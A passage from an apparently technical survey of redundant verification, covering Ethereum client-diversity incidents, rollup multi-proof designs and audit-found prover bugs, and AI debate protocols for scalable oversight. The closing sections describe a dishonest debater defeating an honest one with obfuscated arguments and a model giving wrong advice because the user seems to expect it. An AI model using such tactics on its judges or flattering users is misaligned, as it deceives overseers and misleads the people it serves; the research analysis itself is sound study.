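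Developers found the cause within an hour and soon released corrected clients, yet Holesky went two weeks without finality. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that consensus clients ignore any block that does not descend from a justified checkpoint. Nodes running Lighthouse were therefore stuck on the invalid chain until Lighthouse's developers added a way to block that chain by hand. Validators that had voted for the invalid chain also risked slashing if they switched to the valid one. On 28 February, the teams tried to get enough of these validators to switch at once and accept the penalty, but they did not reach the two thirds needed for finality.

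Finality returned on 10 March, after operators gradually moved to the valid chain. By then, the queue of validators waiting to leave would take about a year and a half to clear, and developers set up a new test network to replace Holesky.

The three clients shared a configuration error, partly because EIP-6110 gave only the main network's address. Shared code does not explain which clients failed, since Erigon grew out of Geth's code and got the address right. In *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, Besu's developers advise others not to rely on defaults and to "fail early instead". A client that refuses to start without an address causes an outage, which is serious when most of the network runs that client, but it does not vote for an invalid block. Developers also designed a command that displays a client's configuration, to reveal mismatches before an upgrade.

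### A shared specification: Sepolia

Pectra reached Sepolia, another test network, on 5 March. Sepolia's deposit contract accepts deposits only from holders of a special token. Each deposit also transfers a token, and the transfer emits its own event. EIP-6110 required clients to treat every event from the contract as a deposit and to raise an error if an event had the wrong format. The transfer event's record was 32 bytes long instead of the 576 bytes of a deposit record, so it had the wrong format.

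All the clients followed this rule, according to *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* by van der Wijden, who works on Geth. Any block containing a deposit was therefore invalid, and nodes that tried to include one produced empty blocks. The developers knew the two people sending deposits and replaced their transactions, which got the network going again. The empty blocks returned a few minutes later because somebody had noticed that the token standard lets anyone transfer zero tokens, even without owning any, and that this emits the same event.

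The correction was simply to ignore events that are not deposits. But a corrected node would accept blocks that the others still rejected, so everyone had to switch at the same time, 14:00 UTC. The team behind Lodestar, a consensus client, accidentally installed the corrected version of Geth early, and its validators missed their blocks until the team went back to the faulty version.

Comparing clients or consulting a referee could not have exposed this fault, because the clients and the referee would all have been applying EIP-6110 as written. Developers later changed the specification and added a test. *Fix Sepolia deposit contract issue* (mpaulucci, 2025) records that ethrex, a newer execution client, needed the same correction. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) ruled out a repeat on the main network, because the deposit contract there emits no such event.

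No client accepted a false result on Sepolia, and finality continued throughout. An outage of this kind still matters to refereed delegation because empty blocks contain no transactions, including watchers' challenges. If a long run of blocks were empty, the challenge period could end before a challenge was recorded.

### A sentence with two readings: the BLS12-381 pairing

While developers were still trying to rescue Holesky, the Ethereum Foundation's security team received a report that Geth and Nethermind disagreed about another part of Pectra. The operation in question helps programs on the chain to verify signatures. It takes pairs of points on an elliptic curve called BLS12-381, applies a function e to each pair, and tests whether

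e(P₁, Q₁) · e(P₂, Q₂) · … · e(Pₖ, Qₖ) = 1

The output is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. The point at infinity behaves like zero in ordinary addition, and any pair that contains it contributes a factor of 1. The specification worded this badly: "If any input is the infinity point, pairing result will be 1." Its author meant the result for that pair, but Nethermind's developers took it to mean the result of the whole operation.

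Suppose the first of two pairs contains the point at infinity and the second gives a factor g other than 1. The product is g, so the correct output is 0, but Nethermind returned 1. An attacker who controlled one of the pairs could have made a failing check pass.

Nethermind passed all three of the report's test cases and Geth only one, so Geth seemed to be at fault. According to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025), the team consulted cryptographers and concluded that the specification was misleading and Nethermind had to change. Further tests found no other client with the fault. Nethermind published its correction 70 minutes after the team confirmed the problem, when the operation was live only on Holesky.

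This fault came from the specification, as Sepolia's did, but here the teams had read the text differently, so comparing their clients could expose it. Comparison also exposed most of the ambiguities in the reactor project described earlier. But comparing the clients did not show which one was right. A referee who took the sentence literally would have ruled for Nethermind, and if every team had read it literally, the tests would have passed.

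### An outage in one client: Prysm

On 4 December 2025, hours after another upgrade, nearly all nodes running Prysm became too slow to do their work. They had received votes that referred to an old block, sent by nodes lagging behind the network. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt the network's state at that block, and some nodes were doing this more than 700 times at once.

Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, by the company that develops Prysm, reports that participation fell to 75% of the network. Over 42 epochs, 248 of 1,344 blocks were missing, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) reports that more than 30% of blocks were missing at the worst point. Operators could fix the problem by changing one setting, and participation was back above 95% within four and a half hours. Finality never stopped, because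 the other clients did not share the bug and the validators running them held more than two thirds of the stake.

Prysm had failed in much the same way in May 2023, when votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and Teku. Finality stopped twice, for four epochs and then for nine. Participation dropped as low as 30.7%, although Prysm's share of the network was only about 33%. No invalid block resulted in either year. But the votes in 2023 were a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, and two clients failed on them together without a common configuration or an error in the specification.

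Lighthouse kept working in 2023 because it dropped the old votes. Prysm's developers admit that this was the better choice on the day. They had designed Prysm to keep track of many competing chains in case the network ever split badly, and in a split like that, dropping votes would have caused trouble. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this kind of difference makes clients less likely to fail together.

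### Who runs which client

Nobody knows the shares exactly, because a node does not have to reveal its software. Two published estimates for execution clients differ considerably:

| Execution client | *Client diversity*, October 2025 | stake.fish, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geth | 41% | about 50% |
| Nethermind | 38% | about 25% |
| Besu | 16% | about 10% |
| Erigon | 3% | about 7% |
| Reth | 2% | about 8% |

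The October figures come from a site that collects operators' own reports and guesses the rest. stake.fish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026*, an overview by a company that runs validators, puts no client's share above two thirds. That is a clear improvement on the 84% share Geth had when Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reported an outage that took 8% of validators offline. At that share, the same bug in Geth would have stopped finality.

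But limiting each client's portion of the stake protects the network only from faults unique to one client. Geth and Nethermind together have 79% of the stake by one estimate and 75% by the other, so an error common to those two could make an invalid chain final. The three clients that failed on Holesky together have 95% or 85% of the stake by the same estimates.

For consensus clients, *Client diversity* puts Lighthouse at 43%, Prysm at 31% and Teku at 14%. These figures may be older than their October date suggests, because the program that produced them, which guesses the client from the blocks it produces, stopped working during 2025. Data Always (2025), in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, instead used the requests that many validators send to a relay, a service that supplies ready-made blocks. These requests usually identify the client. In the second week of December 2025,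 validators using only Lighthouse accounted for 45% of the blocks for which the relay received requests. Including every validator that might have used Lighthouse alongside other clients raises the figure to 69%.

Offchain Labs quotes another estimate from the same week that puts Lighthouse above 56%. By any of these figures, an outage in Lighthouse alone would stop finality. It is less certain that a wrong result in Lighthouse could become final, because only the upper bound of 69% exceeds two thirds. Participation fell by about a quarter when nearly all Prysm nodes failed. This is only a rough check on the estimates, but it suggests that Prysm's share was somewhat below 31%.

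### What diversity costs

Developers must implement every change to Ethereum in five or six execution clients and as many consensus clients, and each implementation adds its own bugs. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective*, which covers the upgrade of December 2025, lists 39 important issues in eleven clients. Most look unrelated, such as a crash on invalid data in one client and a stalled download in another. Prysm, Lighthouse and Lodestar all had trouble with the code that determines whose turn it is to propose a block, though Lodestar's was only slow. But as Knight and Leveson told their critics, such a list cannot establish that the bugs are independent.

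Having several clients also creates a risk that the network will split when they disagree. If every node had run Nethermind, its reading of the pairing rule would have become the rule, and the network could not have split over it, though all users would have had the same bad signature check.

Operators can reduce their own exposure by connecting a validator to several clients and voting only when enough of them agree. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* quotes one operator that runs five execution clients and six consensus clients. The protection depends on how many clients must agree. A validator connected to the five execution clients involved on Holesky would have voted for the invalid block if it required three matching answers. If it required four, it would not have voted, and its owner would have lost some rewards.

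Running several clients takes work. Besu's developers ran their client with five different consensus clients on Holesky, but found that maintaining five configurations was slow in an emergency and decided to cut back to two.

### AI tools and the same faults

AI tools are also adding to the teams' work. Teku's developers normally receive about 100 vulnerability reports a year, but in November 2026 EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* reported that the number had risen sharply as AI got better at finding flaws. Consensys, the company behind Teku and Besu, thinks the workload could cause mistakes. *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security* (Mathew, 2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation's security team has also had to change how it sorts reports.

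One of the bugs that AI agents helped to find was in gossipsub, the layer that carries blocks and votes between nodes. *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus* (Smith, 2026) explains that a remote attacker could use it to crash a node. This is an outage fault, like Prysm's, but clients written by different teams can share networking code through a library. After Holesky, Besu's team realised that it had a similar dependence on an outside library for processing deposits, and it began to review such libraries wherever a mistake could split the chain.

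A tool that has found a bug in one client can search the others for the same bug with little extra effort, which should make shared coding mistakes rarer. It is less likely to help in a case like Sepolia, where the code did what the document required, unless someone also uses it to check the document itself for errors.

AI could also make clients more alike if their developers rely on the same few models to write code. Ron and colleagues' experiment suggests this, because the same mistake recurred across programming languages. Nobody appears to have counted such mistakes in Ethereum's clients. Until someone does, different teams and languages are weaker evidence of independence than they were when people wrote all the code.

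## Multi-proof systems in rollups

A rollup is a blockchain that executes transactions on its own computers and posts the results to Ethereum as state roots, hashes that each summarize every account on the rollup. A contract on Ethereum holds the money that users have moved to the rollup and pays withdrawals according to the roots it has accepted. Anyone who gets the contract to accept a false root can therefore withdraw other people's money.

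The contract cannot re-execute the transactions, so it relies on proofs, which come in three kinds. Optimistic rollups use a *dispute game*, in which the contract accepts a root unless somebody challenges it in time, and a search like the one described earlier settles any challenge. A *zero-knowledge (ZK) proof* is a short cryptographic proof that a particular program produces the claimed root, and the contract can check it in a single transaction. The third kind comes from a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, an isolated part of a computer that runs a fixed program and signs the result with a key the computer's owner cannot read. A multi-proof system uses two or more of these kinds for the same result.

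### Valid proofs of wrong results

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained why one proof may not be enough in his 2022 slides *Hardening rollups with multi-proofs*. One ZK system for Ethereum-style transactions had 34,469 lines of code, which he did not expect to be free of bugs "for a long long time".

A bug can let a false root through in two ways. If the fault is in the proof system, the contract can accept a proof that has no valid execution behind it. If the fault is in the program, the program departs from the rollup's rules, and even an honest operator can run it, get a wrong root and post it with a valid proof.

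A serious fault in a proof system may let an attacker prove any root, so an attacker who has broken two proof systems can make both support the same false root. A fault in the program a prover runs produces one particular wrong root, and two unrelated program faults would usually produce different roots. But if both provers run the same program, one bug gives them the same wrong root.

Other bugs stop a prover from proving a true root. These steal nothing, but they can halt withdrawals.

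### Rules for combining proofs

Suppose each prover has a 1% chance of a fault that lets a false root through and a 1% chance of a fault that stops it from proving a true one. Suppose also that an attacker finds and uses every fault that exists. The middle column below applies the beta-factor model, with a tenth of the faults common to all provers.

| Rule | False root accepted, independent faults | False root accepted, a tenth of faults shared | True root blocked, independent faults |
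|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two proofs is enough | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.01% |
| Both proofs required | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.99% |
| Two of three proofs required | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Requiring both proofs is about 200 times safer than accepting either one, but it blocks true results about 200 times as often. Shared faults make the two stricter rules roughly four to eleven times riskier but hardly matter when either proof is enough.

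Buterin's slides also describe a design with two provers and a governing body that settles disagreements between them. This amounts to a two-of-three system with people as the third prover. The governing body cannot overrule the provers when they agree, which protects users if the body is corrupt but also prevents it from correcting an error that both provers share.

*Working Group to Accelerate L2 Multiproving*, a plan to make multi-proof systems standard, says that users need only trust that at least one implementation is correct and honest. One such implementation is enough to block false roots only if the contract requires every proof. A two-of-three system needs two sound provers, and a system that accepts either proof needs both to be sound. The plan also calls it "astronomically unlikely" that provers from different teams and codebases would share a critical bug, but the experiments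 with student programmers and coding agents do not support that claim.

*2FA zk-rollups using SGX*, by Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, proposes requiring both a ZK proof and a signature from an Intel SGX enclave. An attacker would have to break both. Drake expects little loss of availability, because hundreds of enclaves could register before launch and keep working even if Intel refused to approve new ones. Governance could also remove the enclave requirement.

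One reply to Drake pointed out that a second proof system can delay the discovery of bugs. A rollup with one system tends to attract attackers while it still holds little money, so its bugs are found early. With two systems, a bug in one causes no loss and may go unnoticed until somebody breaks the other, when far more money is at stake. Drake suggested a reward for breaking either system alone, rising by perhaps 10 ether a day.

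Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025) recommends a two-of-three system with a ZK prover, an enclave and a dispute game. A root that the ZK prover and the enclave both approve becomes final at once. If only one approves it, the root must wait seven days and also win the dispute game. Buterin derives this mix from three requirements, with a security council, a committee that can intervene in emergencies, as a possible fourth voter:

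- ZK provers and enclaves must have at least two votes between them, because the dispute game and the council are too slow for instant finality.
- Enclaves and the council must have fewer than two votes between them, because both require users to trust somebody.
- ZK provers must have fewer than two votes, because they still have many bugs and share code.

ZK provers must have a vote, because otherwise enclaves would need two, which the second requirement forbids. A ZK prover and an enclave therefore get one vote each and the council gets none, so the third vote goes to the dispute game.

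Buterin warns that an attacker may find a bug in one proof system and keep it secret until a bug turns up in another. He would still let a second ZK system settle the dispute game. For a false root to pass, the first system would have to prove the false root while the second failed to prove the correct one, and he considers this much less likely than two false proofs. His estimate is plausible for faults in the proof systems themselves. But if both systems run a program with the same wrong rule, that rule can produce both failures, so the first system can prove the false root and the second cannot prove the correct one.

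### When people should overrule a proof

In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) calculated how much power a security council should have. He compared the three stages by which Ethereum developers grade rollups. In his model, each council member independently has a 10% chance of failing, and the proof system fails with probability p. A failed member approves wrong results and refuses to approve right ones.

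| Stage | Power of the council | Chance that the rollup fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four of seven members can overrule the proof | 0.27% |
| 1 | Six of eight members can overrule the proof | 0.038p + 0.002% |
| 2 | The council cannot overrule the proof | p |

At Stage 1, a failure of the proof system does harm only if at least three members also fail, leaving fewer than six to correct it. The chance that at least three members fail is 3.8%. The constant term is the chance that six or more members fail and impose a wrong result themselves.

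By these formulas, Stage 1 is safest if p is between about 0.0024% and 7%. The council should decide alone if the proof system is less reliable than that, and not intervene if it is more reliable.

Buterin acknowledges that council members can have "common mode failures", since they might collude or fall victim to the same hack or threat. If there is a 0.1% chance that a single event compromises the whole council, Stage 2 becomes safer than Stage 1 once p falls below about 1 in 940, instead of 1 in 41,000. Stage 1 offers some protection by requiring at least three of the eight members to come from outside the rollup's main organisation, so an attack on that organisation alone would capture at most five of the six votes needed.

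The model treats Stage 2 as if it had a single proof system. If there are several, the council can act when there is a provable bug, such as two of them disagreeing, but it may only choose between their answers. A higher stage doesn't guarantee a sound proof system. L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, cites Buterin's calculation and notes that a team can easily deploy a very unsafe Stage 2 rollup.

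### Base's system

Base, a rollup that began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has used a multi-proof system since May 2026. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reported that Base held $4.38 billion when the system launched.

Base's specification, *Proof System*, describes how a result reaches Ethereum. An enclave in Amazon's cloud re-executes a range of blocks and signs the resulting root. The *proposer* checks the root against its own record of the chain, then posts it to Ethereum. Anyone who finds that a posted root is wrong can submit a ZK proof, which overrides the enclave's signature and wins them the proposer's deposit. According to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, a range is 600 blocks long, with an intermediate root every 30 blocks. A challenger only has to disprove one intermediate root.

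Either kind of proof is enough for a root to be accepted. According to L2BEAT, a root with one proof becomes final after five days, and a root with both becomes final after one day. The launch specification had set the single-proof period at seven days.

Base (2026) says that an attacker would have to compromise several independent systems to abuse the fast withdrawals. But an attacker who has broken only one can wait out the five days instead. Safety then depends on a watcher who notices the false root in time and can produce a proof against it.

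Base also has a contradiction alarm. If somebody produces two valid proofs of the same kind for conflicting results, the contract permanently stops accepting proofs of that kind. Whether this helps depends on the fault:

- If an attacker steals an enclave's key and signs a false root, a watcher can override it with a ZK proof of the right one.
- If the ZK proof system accepts a forged proof, a watcher can make an honest proof of the right root. The two ZK proofs contradict each other and set off the alarm.
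- If the ZK program itself computes a wrong root, an honest run also produces that root. The watcher has no proof of the right one, so there is no contradiction.

The alarm protects against false results but somewhat reduces availability. Anyone who can forge ZK proofs can also permanently disable the ZK prover, leaving only the enclaves that Base's operators approve.

Having two ways to prove a result does not ensure that anyone uses the second. New roots from Base normally arrive every 48 minutes, but L2BEAT recorded none for more than 23 hours on 8 and 9 October 2026, even though anyone could have posted one with a ZK proof.

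### The code that Base's provers share

Base's specifications *TEE Prover* and *ZK Prover* describe two separate services. But bug reports from a public audit before launch show that both services used the same component, the proof executor, for at least part of the *state-transition code*, which computes how transactions change accounts.

Two of these reports describe the same fault in the same dozen lines of one file. Programs on Base can request the current price of a type of data storage that Base does not offer, and Base's nodes always return 1. The proof executor instead derived a price from a field in the previous block that Base uses for another purpose. For one block on Base's test network, it calculated 5. A program that acted on the price could therefore end in different states on Base's nodes and in the proof executor.

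remot3 (2026), in *State root derivation divergence between base reth node and base proof executor*, described the consequence for the enclave. It signs a root only if its own re-execution gives the same one, so it would refuse to sign the correct root from Base's nodes. For the ZK prover, Brainiac5 (2026), in *zk proof executor derives blobbasefee from base s da footprint header field*, showed that somebody could obtain a valid proof of the wrong root.

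The enclave would also have signed that wrong root if somebody had submitted it, because it compares a claim only with its own result. The two proofs would have agreed, so there would have been no alarm and the wait would have been only one day. Base's proposer should have prevented this by checking the root against its own node. An outside attacker would more likely have had only a ZK proof and waited the full period. Watchers would have seen the error on their nodes, but neither prover could have produced a proof of the right root for them.

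People would have had to step in. They still can on Base, which L2BEAT places at Stage 1. At Stage 2, the council may act only on a provable bug, and two provers that agree provide no evidence of a bug.

A fault that Base's nodes also share would be even harder to notice. Base's *Challenger* describes software that looks for false roots by comparing them with the chain's state. Since the May upgrade, Base has supported only one execution client and one consensus client, so nearly every watcher gets that state from the same code.

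The ZK prover also contains some of this code. According to *ZK Proof Executor Uses Wrong Azul Precompile Semantics* (Brainiac5, 2026), the prover starts from the nodes' table of built-in operations and replaces several with faster versions. A bug in an operation it doesn't replace would make the nodes and the ZK prover compute the same wrong root.

Replacing operations with faster versions caused a different problem, which the report rates as critical. One replacement lacked a size limit that Base's nodes enforce, so the ZK prover could accept a transaction step that the nodes rejected. If the enclave kept the limit, the two provers would have disagreed and exposed the error, as intended. But Base's rules let the ZK proof override the enclave, so the faulty proof would still have been accepted.

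Other designs share less code between provers. *Native proof verification* includes a contract that requires both a proof from an enclave running Geth and a ZK proof of execution by Reth. A bug in either client should produce a mismatch. Puffer's *tee multi prover* describes a rollup that runs different clients inside enclaves and compares their results. This protects the rollup from a bug in one client but not from a fault in the enclaves.

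The toolkit for SP1, the ZK system that Base uses, has an optional enclave check that *sp1-sdk 6.2.2* calls "2-factor authentication". The enclave signs the outputs of a program's execution. If it runs the same program as the ZK prover, it can expose a fault in the proof system, but a bug in the program will affect both.

### Faults in the safeguards

The audit also found mistakes in the mechanisms for correcting a false result. These reports concern the code before launch:

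- The official ZK service produced intermediate roots every 10 blocks, while the contract expected one every 30. According to Immunefi's *hardcoded 10 block zk witness interval makes 30 block challenge proofs unverifiable*, the contract would have rejected its challenges, and a false enclave claim could have outlasted the dispute period.
- The alarm blocked new proofs but did not cancel old ones. silverologist (2026), in *stale proofs in other games remain decisive*, showed that a claim accepted before the alarm could still become final afterwards. Nobody could contradict it any longer either, because the contract had stopped checking proofs of that kind.
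- Pausing the system disabled the alarm while claims could still pass, as silverologist (2026), in *pause blocks verifier nullification but not game resolution*, reported.

Base could require both proofs by changing one setting, but if its alarm had then disabled either prover, the loss of availability would have been permanent. Meadowlark14896 (2026) pointed out that claims still needing a second proof could never have received one.

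### Faults that affect every prover of one kind

Anyone may run a ZK prover for Base, but all provers run the same program, so adding operators gives no protection against a bug in it. Oxastronatey (2026) reported that this program checked the final root but took the number of the final block from unverified input. A valid proof for a short range of blocks could therefore pass as a proof for a longer one.

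A fault in SP1 would affect more than Base. According to L2BEAT, Mantle, Celo, X Layer and Morph use the same verifier contract code. Succinct, which develops SP1, reports more than 35 customers in *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1*. These customers benefit from one another's audits and tests, but a single bug could affect them all on the same day.

Enclaves share hardware weaknesses. Base acknowledges known attacks by people with physical access to the machine. In 2025, several research teams demonstrated such attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. If the same method works on every chip of a type, adding more enclaves of that type doesn't protect against it. Base's enclaves are in Amazon's data centres, where outsiders can't easily reach them, but users then have to trust Amazon, as well as whoever approves the enclaves. L2BEAT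 notes that three of six signers on a Coinbase committee can change the list of approved enclaves without Base's Security Council.

### Several proofs for each Ethereum block

Ethereum's developers want to use ZK proofs on the main chain too, so that validators can check a block without executing it. The Ethereum Foundation's *realtime proving* (2025) proposes that validators download several proofs of each block from different ZK systems, as an extension of client diversity. *EIP-8025* (Wedderburn, Drake and colleagues, 2025) is a draft standard for these proofs, and the Ethereum Foundation's *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* (2026) sets out the work needed to make them a practical alternative to execution.

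The proofs are meant to be optional for now. *EIP-8025* (Francesco and Ignacio, 2026) proposed them for Hegotá, a future upgrade, and kept them outside the rules by which nodes choose the chain. This limits the damage a bug could do while developers gain experience.

MEXC reports that a validator would accept a block once three of five proofs pass. *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* gives a target of 300 KiB per proof, so three proofs would add a modest amount of data to each block, nearly a megabyte.

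Five proofs are less diverse than they seem if they share parts. A comment on the draft in *EIP-8025* suggests labelling each proof with both its proof system and the program it runs, because either may need a correction. The labels would also show how many proofs one fault could affect. If the five proofs use only two programs, at least three must use the same one, which is enough for a bug in that program to approve a false block. With three programs divided 2–2–1, a bug in one can corrupt or block at most two proofs, which leaves three good ones. The same applies to the proof systems. Littlewood and Miller's rule gives the same division, though for systems in which only one program has to work correctly.

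The choice of parts will matter more as validators stop executing blocks. The Ethereum Foundation plans to raise the limit on computation per block once validators with a supermajority of the stake are comfortable with ZK clients. If validators with more than two thirds of the stake then relied on proofs affected by the same bug, they could finalize an invalid block.

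## What counts as honest when the prover is an AI model

A server that faithfully runs an ordinary program produces the right output by definition, and it has no beliefs that could differ from its report. A language model, however, can run exactly as specified and still be wrong about the world.

Suppose a parent asks a medical model when to give peanuts to a baby with a high risk of allergy. The model replies that the child should avoid them until the age of three. Doctors used to give this advice, but later trials found that eating peanut early lowers the risk. The model learned the old advice from its training data and repeats it however the parent words the question. Whether it is honest depends on which of four things the word means:

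- *Faithful execution:* the server ran the specified weights on the specified input.
- *Sincerity:* the model reports what it believes.
- *Honest play:* the prover follows the strategy that a protocol sets for honest provers.
- *Truth:* the answer is correct.

The peanut answer is faithful and sincere but false. Whether it counts as honest play depends on the protocol. Refereed delegation asks only for faithful execution, so the server passes, but a debater who has to defend the correct answer would fail. Other combinations are possible too:

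| What happens | Faithful | Sincere | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the old advice and gives it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model knows the new advice but gives the old because the parent seems to expect it | Yes | No | No |
| The operator secretly runs a cheaper model, which knows the new advice and gives it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model believes the old advice but argues for the new because a debate assigned it that side | Yes | No | Yes |

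Tests of AI models often confuse honesty with accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which compares models' statements with their beliefs, points out that developers often treat truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty, although most measure accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about debate experiments, which usually count the debater with the correct answer as the honest one. An opponent that sincerely believes the wrong answer may argue just as well.

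A model's beliefs are hard to measure. Carro and colleagues put each of 300 moral and other contested questions to four models five times, then reworded the questions. They had to discard 155 questions because at least one model changed its position.

Refereed delegation of a model's computation can certify only faithful execution. If two data centres run the medical model with reproducible arithmetic, as in *Verde*, they return the same sentence about peanuts and no dispute begins. If one operator knows that the advice has changed and returns the new advice instead, its server loses the resulting dispute, even though its medical answer is correct. This ruling is right because the client asked what the model would output. A client who wants to know about peanuts needs a referee who can judge the medical claim itself.

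### Honest play in debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a game of this kind. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say experiments will have to test in each setting.

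Irving and colleagues do not assume that one debater is honest, but hope that honesty will result from optimal play. To analyse the game, they replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The first debater can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, until H accepts. With a polynomial number of statements, this form can express every question in PSPACE.

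Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent names a half with a false count. The debaters repeat this on the chosen half, about 100 times in all, until one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The search resembles the one in refereed delegation, but the debaters need to know the right counts. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly a million billion steps for the whole range.

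Unlimited computing power removes this difficulty. An optimal player can work out the answer to any question the game covers, so it is never sincerely mistaken, and sincerity, honest play and truth coincide again. Real models can at best play close to optimally. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters will still try to be honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

They also want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the question is too hard to settle. This gives an uncertain model an honest way to play, but it does not help the peanut model, which is confident in its answer.

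Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited how much work an honest debater must do. In their definition, debater A argues for yes and debater B for no, and two conditions must hold for some c > ½ > s:

- If the true answer is yes and A plays honestly, Pr[judge accepts] ≥ c, whatever B does.
- If the true answer is no and B plays honestly, Pr[judge accepts] ≤ s, whatever A does.

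The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Human judgement is modelled as an *oracle*, a black box that answers short questions. For a deterministic task that takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the judge consults a human a fixed number of times, however long the task is. For example, a model could draft a long contract while a person reads only a few sentences of it.

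The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in enough detail that people could, with enormous effort, check all of it. The oracle also defines which answer is correct. If the people consulted believe the old peanut advice, the debater who plays honestly will defend it and win.

A debater that argues honestly for the correct answer can still misbehave. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can follow the rules and still disclose information in the transcript that it should not.

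### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often get around an honest one by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. *Debate update* calls this an *obfuscated argument*.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, illustrates the problem. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater shows that a fast test finds the number composite and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably telling which would amount to factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further leads to the same difficulty.

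The judge hears one debater insist that every step is almost certainly right and the other that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake. If one step of a 10,000-step false argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But in debates about physics problems, they could not find a feature that distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones. A debater can build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then arguing that it supports the answer.

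A debater can be sincere and right and still be unable to win, because it may have reached its answer by a completely different route from its opponent's argument. A doctor, similarly, may recognise an illness from experience without being able to derive the diagnosis step by step. An honest server in refereed delegation never has this problem, because it has its own trace of the same program to compare with its opponent's.

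One honest debater is enough only if it can also find its opponent's mistakes. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument.

### Betting on where the mistake is

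Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
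4. They break down that subclaim in the same way, and so on, until a human judges the last one.

At each stage, Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and larger errors earn her more. Bob therefore only has to avoid errors that Alice can detect. Suppose she splits a false argument into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, on which Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she earns very little.

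To win with a true claim, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4. A proof with 1,000 steps, all necessary, has ρ = 1,000, because one error in a random step gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but invalidates the proof.

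Without stability, Bob could hide a large error about the conclusion behind tiny errors about the subclaims, and Alice would gain too little by exposing them. An honest Alice can therefore lose with a true but unstable argument. False arguments still lose on average, whether or not they are stable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The stability parameter ρ also affects how many debates training requires. With five levels of subclaims and ρ = 4, it takes on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful training signal.

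An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable Bob exists but gives no way to train him. The proof builds him with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it. His size also grows with 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims per round and about a billion for ten. The guarantee for false arguments holds only on average over questions, so Bob may still do badly on a particular one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees.

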